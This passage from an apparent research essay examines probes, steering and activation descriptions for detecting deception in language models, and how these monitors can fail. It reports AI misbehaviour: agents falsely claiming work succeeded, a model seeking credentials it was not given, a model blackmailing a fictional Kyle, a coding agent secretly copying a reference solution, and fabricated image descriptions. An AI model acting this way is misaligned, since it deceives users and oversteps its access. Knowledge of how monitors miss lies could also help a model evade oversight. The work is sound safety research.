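A probe for deception could avoid the problem of labels, since researchers train it on the distinction they want, but they first have to define that distinction. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of its intentions. A true statement can therefore be a knowing falsehood if the model believes it is false.

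They trained their probes on 163,016 conversations. In most of them, the assistant answers a question, honestly or not, and then answers a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" The table shows whether the follow-up reply is true.

| Earlier answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| honest | true | false |
| deceptive | false | true |

A monitor that adds a fixed score for each fact gets at most three of the four cells right, as with word order and voice in the sentences about the doctor. A person could still work out the answer from a feature list that contained both facts. The limitation comes from adding up the scores, so an alarm with a fixed weight for each latent can fail even when every latent is correct.

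Hollinsworth and colleagues tested several kinds of probe. The most flexible is a small transformer that compares activations across tokens and layers. In one experiment, two models denied having the same hidden goal. One had been trained to have that goal and was lying, and the other didn't have it. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but this probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

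On its own, this comparison could reflect some general difference between the two models. But probes also distinguished one model's real hidden goal from goals it didn't have, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. Together, the results are strong evidence that the probes detect a relation between the goal in the text and the model that denies it. The relation might be familiarity with the goal rather than belief that the denial is false, although the probes' training makes this less likely.

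Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in this setting, but better probes succeed. The earlier failure came from weak probes, so we can't conclude from it that the models' activations lacked the information.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for falsification, such as an agent's false claims about its work. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsified transcripts when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to give them on 1%. An auditor who saw only the AUROC would greatly overestimate how many cases the probe would catch.

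The agents in that experiment were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe therefore detected how GLM represented another model's falsification. That can be useful for monitoring, but it can't show whether Gemini represented its own claims as false.

### What did the probe learn to detect?

Researchers often produce examples of lying by telling a model to lie, but a probe trained on these examples can learn to recognise the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this by inserting responses that made no claim about the relevant fact, and so could not be lies about it. Probes trained to separate honest from deceptive instructions still distinguished the two conditions. When the model gave its own answers in a game, such probes did not consistently give higher scores to actual lies. This failure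 comes from the training labels and would happen even if the model's activations recorded every lie perfectly.

Training a probe only on honest answers creates a different ambiguity, because the correct answer is always the same as the answer the model gives, and the probe could learn either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* found that such probes read the true answer from the middle layers even when the model was about to lie, but gave the opposite of the truth in later layers. An auditor who looked only at a late layer might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the truth.

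These findings make it harder to interpret *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). The paper trained probes on short factual statements under different prompts, one of which told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and tested them on ten sets of more realistic conversations. It concluded that the probes detect intent rather than particular content. The new conversations are a serious test, but a probe that works on new topics may still be detecting that the model was told to deceive.

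The model may also have no intent to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model in a fictional scenario may be playing a deceptive character. If a detector doesn't flag the model's answer, we can't tell whether it missed a lie or correctly recognised a performance. The activations might represent deception by the character in both cases, but the model would be trying to deceive the person reading its answer only in the first.

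### Does steering change the right participant?

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) steered a Gemma model's latents with labels related to deception, dishonesty and manipulation in a game where players with secret roles may lie about who they are. Only one of these latents could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't, and its label was "People falling for deception or trickery".

That label describes the victims, but strengthening the latent made the model the deceiver. This looks like the steering error in the worked example, though a bad label could also explain it. A passage about people who fall for a trick usually mentions the trick and the person behind it, so the latent may represent the whole event. Strengthening it might then make deception more likely in the next sentence, where the model is the speaker. Comparing the latent's activity at each name in "Anna tricked Ben"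 and "Ben tricked Anna" would help show whether it responds specifically to victims.

Other latents had effects that were even harder to predict from their labels. Strengthening the latent labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions. Fully suppressing three latents at once sometimes stopped the lying but also made the text much less coherent.

Anthropic found a different problem in Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model searched for login credentials that it hadn't been given. Weakening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching because the model used ordinary methods instead. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused the task as unsafe. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. This isn't a binding failure,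 since no participants have swapped roles, but it shows that a feature whose label names an action may not represent an intention.

The emotion vectors are a more direct example of vectors that aren't tied to one person. In one scenario, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed Kyle in 22% of trials. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, while weakening it, or strengthening "calm", reduced it to zero. Because "desperate" is also active for Kyle's distress, someone might strengthen it to make the assistant more responsive to that distress and get more blackmail instead.

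The steered assistant's reasoning became frantic, which suggests that the vector mainly changed the assistant's own apparent state. But Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model throughout the evaluation, so the result doesn't separate that effect from a change in how the model represented Kyle. Steering only at Kyle's email, and then only at the assistant's reasoning, would show how much the choice of tokens determines whether the vector affects the representation of Kyle or of the assistant. Even the right participant's vector may not be the most effective one to steer with, since a vector that predicts behavior well doesn't necessarily change it well.

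### What could supply the missing roles?

Role-specific latents are more practical here than they were for a vocabulary of 10,000 nouns. Many audits mainly concern the user and the assistant, so a few latents such as "the assistant deceives the user" could cover the most important cases. Training data contains many conversations, so a model has plenty of opportunity to learn such features. The auditor would still have to test each latent on matched conversations with the roles reversed, because the assistant might happen to be the deceiver in all of the latent's most active passages even if it responds to deception by either one. Agents that work with several people, documents and other agents would need more latents, or a way of binding roles to new participants.

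A follow-up question can bring the relevant information to one known place. When Hollinsworth and colleagues monitored agents, some of which had a hidden task, they added a question after every step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The question specifies whose actions and whose request matter, so this doesn't have to be inferred from a general "deception" feature. On one set of agent tasks, the strongest probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. On another set, which had long transcripts, they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to avoid too many false alarms.

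Descriptions written as sentences can also express roles. For two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that probes ran on every transcript during most of the training after pretraining. For many of the worrying transcripts, a separate tool then translated activations into short descriptions. One description, "I think you're testing how I respond to a request for malware instructions", shows who is testing whom, which a list of "testing", "user" and "assistant" would not.

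The same method found a case where Claude described an image it couldn't see. Its answer gave no sign of a problem, but the descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned fabrication. In another transcript, a probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly picked out a coding agent that had copied from a reference solution without telling the user. An auditor who looked only at probes with worrying names might overlook this warning. But Anthropic also ran probes for reward hacking and dishonesty, so this case alone doesn't show that the expected probes failed.

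Anthropic warns that the descriptions can contain invented details, and that they show what the model associates with a situation, not necessarily what it is reasoning about. Such errors could easily involve roles. If the tool can detect "testing", "user" and "assistant" but not who is testing whom, it can still write a fluent sentence by assigning the roles in the more likely way. Checking the tool on role-reversed conversations would show whether the roles in its descriptions come from the activations.

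Attribution graphs add information about causes. Each point in a graph is a feature at a particular token, and each link estimates how much one feature affected another or the output. In the false report, a graph might show that the failed test influenced the claim of success. In the false doctor conversation, it might show that the user's claim influenced the assistant's suspicion. The two graphs could differ even if their features had the same labels. But early versions of the method took the attention weights as given, so they could show that information passed between two tokens without explaining why attention had connected them. The auditor needs that explanation when a model binds items with matching identifiers.

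Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt proposed "propositional probes", which are designed to read whole facts. One set of probes detects people and attributes at individual tokens, and a further test uses binding information to match them. The output is a statement such as "Greg is a nurse" instead of a list containing Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist. Using these probes in an audit would directly test whether bound facts can be monitored.

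Deception is a difficult target for this approach, because either participant can be the deceiver or the deceived, and the model may never represent "the assistant deceives the user" as one fact. The false test report is an easier target. A propositional probe could look for the pairs "login, failed" and "parser, passed" in the activations at the test output, and an auditor could compare them with what the assistant wrote. If those pairs are present and the model still uses them while writing the opposite, the report is knowingly false. If the model has already paired "login" with "passed", the report is more likely a mistake.
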